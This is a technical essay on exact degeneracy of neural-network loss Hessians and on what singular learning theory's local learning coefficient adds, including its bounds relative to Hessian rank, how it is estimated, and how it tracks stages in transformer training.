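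- **Logit shift (3 directions).** Adding the same amount to both outputs, or logits, leaves the probabilities unchanged. One can do this through the final biases or through the weights from either neuron in the last hidden layer.
- **Inactive neurons (2 directions).** Two negative weights in the middle layer only help to keep a neuron switched off. They can change in size without any effect on the output.
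- **Redundant biases (3 directions).** Once the logit shift is set aside, the network has five bias directions left, but to first order they can change the classifier in only two ways.

On each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, the difference between the two outputs is a linear function with two slopes and an offset. Small parameter changes can adjust only these six numbers, which explains the six nonzero eigenvalues.

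Rescaling and logit shifts produce at most a few zeros per neuron, whereas the number of weights grows with the square of the width. In wide networks, these zeros make up only a small fraction of the kernel. Arjevani's second task shows that a larger share can come from a hidden layer that is effectively linear. A network with d Gaussian inputs, two hidden layers of d neurons and one output learns the sum of the positive parts of its inputs. At the minima that Arjevani analyses in most detail, the second hidden layer's incoming weights and biases are all positive, so its neurons never switch off. The layer's d² incoming weights therefore affect the output only through d weighted sums.

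At these minima, the Hessian's kernel has dimension d(d + 2), and the network has (2d + 1)(d + 1) parameters. For d = 10 that is 120 of 231, and the fraction approaches one half as d grows. The region with positive second-layer weights and biases also contains many points that are not minima. At almost every point in this region, at least d(d − 1) of the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly zero, regardless of the data or the loss function.

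These extra zeros depend on ReLU being exactly linear on each side of its kink. When Arjevani replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, the zeros from the logit shift remained, but about d² zeros were no longer guaranteed in this region. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so the ReLU results do not directly apply to them.

Arjevani also sketches results for other architectures. At certain minima of a simplified AlexNet with images of n pixels, the Hessian has rank n + 8, no matter how many parameters the later layers have. For a minimal attention model with 3h parameters, the Hessian has 3h − 3 zero eigenvalues at the solution. The query and key weights are both zero at that solution and affect the output only through their product, like a and b at the origin in the two-parameter network, so the loss need not be flat in those directions. However, Arjevani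 constructed these minima, and training need not end at them.

So exact degeneracy of the population loss occurs, even at minima that an ordinary optimiser finds. The proofs cover small or simplified networks on artificial data, mostly with a true parameter available. They do not establish what fraction of the near-zero bulk of eigenvalues in a ResNet or a language model is exactly zero.

### One bulk with two kinds of eigenvalue

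The calculations show that exact zeros and small positive eigenvalues can occur together. Arjevani studies k Gaussian clusters in k dimensions with a bias-free network that has two hidden layers of 2k neurons. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, 4k² + 4k of the 8k² eigenvalues at the minimum are exactly zero. The rest are positive, and all but 2k − 1 of them shrink towards zero as k grows. With 15 clusters, 960 eigenvalues are exactly zero, 811 are among those that shrink with k, and 29 are larger. A smoothed histogram for large k would show the exact zeros and the shrinking eigenvalues as a single bulk.

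Arjevani explains this pattern by symmetry breaking. In a nearby problem with more symmetry than the original, groups of eigenvalues have to be equal. A small change back to the original problem separates them slightly, turning each group into a cluster of nearby eigenvalues. For k Gaussian clusters at random positions, the symmetric version has perpendicular centres. A group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues in that version splits into k − 1 outliers, which is close to the rule of one outlier per class.

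The symmetric version of the 18-parameter network has no final-layer biases, and its six nonzero eigenvalues come in three equal pairs. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, and the largest pair becomes the two outliers that Sagun and colleagues saw in 2016.

This account has some advantages over explanations based on random matrices or on classes alone. It works for very small networks, and it covers the regression task, where the number of outliers grows with d even though there is only one output. The relevant symmetries usually aren't visible in the trained weights. They arise when a symmetry of the data, such as swapping the two input coordinates, combines with a symmetry of the network's derivatives.

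### Curvature that automatic differentiation misses

Researchers usually compute Hessians by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in a program. For ReLU networks, this can return zero when the true value is not zero. Arjevani's example is f(x, w) = max(0, x − w), with x drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For any single x, the function consists of two straight pieces in w, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zero for practically every x, and the average over x is also zero.

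But the second derivative of the averaged function is the Gaussian density at w, which is about 0.4 at w = 0. The average curves smoothly because the kinks of different examples lie at different values of w. Adding more data does not help, since each additional example also contributes zero. A Hessian computed this way can be correct for the training loss and still fail to approach the Hessian of the population loss.

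The missing curvature is in the second-derivative term. Arjevani checked such calculations by comparing values at nearby parameters, which detects the kinks. The Gauss–Newton term needs only first derivatives, so automatic differentiation computes it correctly. It is therefore the better matrix to check for exact zero eigenvalues, provided that N(C − 1) is well above the number of parameters.

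## What singular learning theory takes from the degeneracy and what it adds

A short proof shows that ReLU networks are singular, so measured Hessian spectra aren't needed to establish this. The spectra are relevant to how degenerate trained networks are. In singular learning theory, the measure of this degeneracy depends on more than the Hessian.

### Singularity from symmetry

Wei and colleagues start from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons described above, which leaves the network's output f unchanged. Let a₁, a₂, … be a neuron's incoming weights, b its bias and c₁, c₂, … its outgoing weights. Differentiating f with respect to the scaling factor, at a factor of 1, gives

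Σₖ aₖ ∂f/∂aₖ + b ∂f/∂b − Σᵢ cᵢ ∂f/∂cᵢ = 0

for every input that does not lie exactly on a neuron's kink. Unless all these weights are zero, the first derivatives of f are linearly dependent. The entries of the Fisher information matrix are averages of products of these derivatives, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. At a true parameter, the population Hessian has one too.

This symmetry accounts for only about 0.1% of the directions in the MNIST network with 70 hidden neurons, so the proof does not establish how degenerate such a network is.

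Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU lack this symmetry but are still singular. For example, a neuron's incoming weights have no effect if its outgoing weights are all zero. This kind of degeneracy occurs only at special parameters, which training may never approach. Attention layers of the original transformer design are degenerate everywhere, because one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the key weights. The value and output weights have the same freedom. With heads of dimension 64 in a model of width 768, the two symmetries account for about 4% of the directions in the attention weights.

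Wei and colleagues mention the 2016 spectra only in an appendix. Lau and colleagues later applied the theory to deep networks, as did Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Neither paper cites the spectra of Sagun, Papyan or Ghorbani.

### Why the usual penalty for parameters fails

The Bayesian cost that Sun and Nielsen approximate is also called the free energy. For n examples with training loss Lₙ and a prior φ, it is

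Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The Laplace approximation replaces Lₙ by a quadratic function around its minimum ŵ, which gives

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant.

If the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue, log det H is minus infinity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) drops the last two terms, which hides the problem but leaves a penalty of (d/2) log n.

For VGG11, with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the BIC penalty is about 150 million, or 3,000 per image. Guessing at random among ten classes has a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3 per image, so it scores better under the BIC. Wei and colleagues remark that anyone who followed the BIC would almost never choose a deep network.

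Watanabe's replacement holds for regular and singular models:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1. Taken at face value, the formula can favour VGG11 over guessing only if λ is below about 10,600, which is less than a thousandth of d/2.

The same λ determines how well Bayesian prediction generalises. Averaging predictions over the posterior gives an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth of about λ/n. Using a single best-fitting parameter gives C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

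Wei and colleagues tested this on small networks by freezing the early layers, applying Bayesian inference only to the last one or two, and measuring how fast the error falls with n. Posterior sampling gave estimates of the coefficient between 0.8 and 9.7, and the trained weights alone gave 1.4 to 10.7. The Laplace approximation gave infinity for two layers, as expected, but it also gave 1,121 to 2,155 for the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be valid. Something besides singularity must have gone wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of singularity.

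### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues define a version of λ for a single minimum w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near w* whose population loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε requires λ more bits of precision in the parameters.

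In one dimension, the loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ = ½. For w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Curvature changes only the constant c, so the LLC λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, while the Hessian's eigenvalues can change.

For the two-parameter network f(x) = abx with true function x, the loss (ab − 1)² is below ε in a strip around the hyperbola ab = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ at every minimum. If the true function is zero, the loss is a²b². Away from the origin the minima again lie in such a strip. At the crossing, the part of the square from −1 to 1 with a²b² < ε has area

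4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is still ½, but the extra logarithm means m = 2. With 50,000 examples, this lowers the penalty from about 5.4 to 3.0, not counting the bounded term. The Hessian's rank, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0 at the crossing.

A crossing can also lower λ. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers a neuron that raises its input to the power k, so that f(x) = b(ax)ᵏ. If the true function is zero, λ = 1/(2k). For k = 2, this gives λ = ¼, compared with ½ for any other true function that the network can represent.

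These examples all have two parameters:

| Loss near the minimum | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | 1 | ¾ |
| u² (v has no effect) | 1 | ½ |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 0 | ½ |
| u²v² | 0 | ½, with m = 2 |
| u²v⁴ | 0 | ¼ |

### What the Hessian's rank determines

The rank r of the population Hessian at a minimum does not fix λ, but it limits the possible values. By a standard result called the splitting lemma, there are local coordinates u (r of them) and v (d − r of them) in which

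L(w) − L(w*) = ‖u‖² + R(v).

The remainder R is never negative, and its value, slope and second derivatives are all zero at the minimum.

Dropping R gives a lower bound on λ. Every parameter with ‖u‖² + R(v) < ε also satisfies ‖u‖² < ε, and the volume of that larger set is proportional to ε^(r/2). So V(ε) shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2), and λ ≥ r/2.

For an upper bound, note that R has no cubic part, since a cubic would make it negative on one side. If the loss is smooth enough, R(v) is therefore at most C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C. All parameters with ‖u‖² < ε/2 and ‖v‖⁴ < ε/(2C) then have a loss within the tolerance, and their volume is proportional to ε^(r/2) · ε^((d−r)/4). Combining the bounds gives

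r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Each exact zero eigenvalue of the population Hessian lowers the learning coefficient λ by between ¼ and ½ from its regular value of d/2. A degenerate population Hessian therefore always matters for Bayesian learning, even if the model is only minimally singular. The size of the reduction depends on whether the loss in the kernel directions is flat or rises with the fourth or a higher power, which can't be determined from the Hessian.

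Two papers from November 2026 agree with these bounds. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that r ≤ 2λ at any local minimum of the population loss if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point. The paper also uses the splitting lemma. Graziani quotes the upper bound in a general form and sharpens it for networks with polynomial activations. Directions that come from exact symmetries contribute nothing to λ, so one can subtract their number from d.

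The 18-parameter network with a 12-dimensional kernel has a Hessian of rank r = 6. If its loss were smooth enough, λ would lie between 3 and 6, compared with 9 for a regular model. Seven of the kernel directions come from rescaling and logit shifts, and excluding them lowers the upper bound to 4.25. But a ReLU network's loss may not be smooth enough for these bounds to apply. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the population loss of a single shifted ReLU has continuous second derivatives but discontinuous third derivatives. Such a loss could contain a term like |v|³, which contributes ⅓ to λ instead of the ¼ per direction assumed in the upper bound.

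Muta and Imaizumi also give an example where the rank is misleading. They fit a product of two matrices, with 26 parameters, to a linear function of rank 1. Three parameter settings that compute that function have Hessian ranks of 14, 21 and 12, and LLCs of 7, 10.5 and 7. Judged by rank, the last setting is simpler than the first, but their LLCs are equal because higher-order terms also contribute to the LLC.

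The lower bound holds whenever the second derivatives are continuous, and it contradicts one of Wei and colleagues' results. They estimated λ for a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, and got about 0.56 when the true function used all five neurons. A minimally singular model would have λ = 8, so they concluded that the loss is far from quadratic.

However, small parameter changes can alter this network's output in 16 independent ways. One is a constant shift, and each neuron adds three by changing the slopes and offset on the side where it is active. The Hessian therefore has rank 16, and λ must be at least half the rank, which is 8. The other five directions are rescalings that leave the output exactly unchanged, so the model is minimally singular here and λ is exactly 8. The paper's estimates for the two simpler true functions, 0.53 and 0.54, also violate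 the half-rank bound.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) for a large network directly. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around w*:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch, add Gaussian noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
3. Repeat this many times and average the loss over the steps.
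4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ, where β = 1/log n.

If the steps are small and numerous enough, the visited weights follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where γ is the strength of the pull. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and the pull is negligible, the excess loss ε has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε), whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

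Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, for which exact values are available, and found them accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, though the training loss reached zero in most runs. No exact value is available for this network, so they only compared estimates with one another.

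The estimator does not remove the difficulty of telling small curvatures from exact zeros. If the loss is quadratic with curvature c in some direction, that direction adds

½ · nβc/(nβc + γ)

to the estimate. This is nearly ½ when c is well above γ/(nβ) and nearly zero when c is well below it. The true LLC counts both kinds of direction fully as long as c is not exactly zero. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, but an estimated λ already contains a threshold of its own. In their experiments, the estimate roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues for GELU networks, while the results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the bound.

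### Following the LLC through training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve and then looked for changes in what the models did.

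The language model's training had five stages. In the first 900 steps it learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences and was using the positions of tokens. It then formed an "induction circuit", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Half of this circuit appeared by step 8,500, while the LLC was falling, and the rest by step 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the last stage.

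The regression model also trained in five stages. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. In the next two stages the LLC fell and many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. Many other parameters then no longer affected the output, which Hoogland and colleagues think partly explains the fall in the LLC. Both models went through similar stages when trained from five different random seeds.

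Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) for the regression model. These statistics did not show three of the four stage boundaries. The curvature fell from about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and the curvature rose again from about step 120,000.

The comparison shows that the LLC estimate contains information that the largest curvatures lack. The rest of the spectrum may also contain this information, but Hoogland and colleagues did not track the rank or the smaller eigenvalues. With their settings, the threshold γ/(nβ) is about 1 for the regression model and about 5 for the language model. If the loss is roughly quadratic at that scale, the estimate mostly counts directions whose curvature exceeds the threshold, and a full spectrum would give the same count.

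### Objections to using the theory for deep learning

Watanabe's formulas describe Bayesian learning with unlimited data, whereas people train networks by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the LLC's influence on which solutions a model favours has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, but they suspect that it extends to stochastic gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues cite some support from Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 found sudden transitions between solutions in small networks under both kinds of learning. In the Bayesian examples, however, more data leads to a lower loss and a higher LLC, so the falling LLCs in both transformers still lack a full theoretical explanation.

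Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound that does not depend on Bayesian learning. If training ends within a small distance δ of a true parameter, then with high probability the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most a term proportional to √(λ/n), plus a term proportional to δ² and a small margin. The bound holds for any training method, but it does not explain why gradient descent would find a minimum with a low LLC. The proof uses the Hessian's rank r until the end, where it replaces r with the larger number 2λ. Keeping r would give a tighter bound, so the argument supports the rank as a measure of complexity at least as much as the LLC.

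Another objection is that a low LLC may have little to do with simplicity. Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that it is circular to explain a network's bias towards simple functions by its bias towards low LLCs. Lau and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with the model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ for f₁ and only 1/16 for f₂, so a bias towards low LLCs favours the lookup table. They think real networks may behave differently because their weights act more like a program than like a parameter that mixes two fixed functions, but they offer this only as an intuition.

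The estimates also lack a full justification. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most points in a training run are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values there by pulling the weights back strongly, but they say that why the values are stable is an open problem. They suggest the estimate may describe a different loss function, for which the current weights are at equilibrium. Even at a minimum, Lau and colleagues have only conjectured that the gradual pull gives the same coefficient as a neighbourhood with a sharp edge. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead proposes measuring the volume of nearby parameters that give similar predictions. This method works far from minima without what the paper calls an "ad-hoc localizing term" and needs fewer samples.

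Watanabe's free energy formula can still hold when the true distribution lies outside the model, but it requires a condition called relatively finite variance. This condition has two parts. All the best-fitting parameters must make the same predictions, and for any other parameter, the mean squared difference in log-probability from the best-fitting ones must be at most a constant times the mean difference. Both parts hold if some parameter gives the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

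Language models also improve with more data much more slowly than the λ/n rule predicts, and Wei and colleagues suggest that such scaling laws may reflect new phenomena that arise when no true parameter exists. Muta and Imaizumi's generalisation bound assumes a true parameter, but their inequality r ≤ 2λ between the Hessian's rank and the LLC holds for analytic losses even if the model cannot represent the truth.
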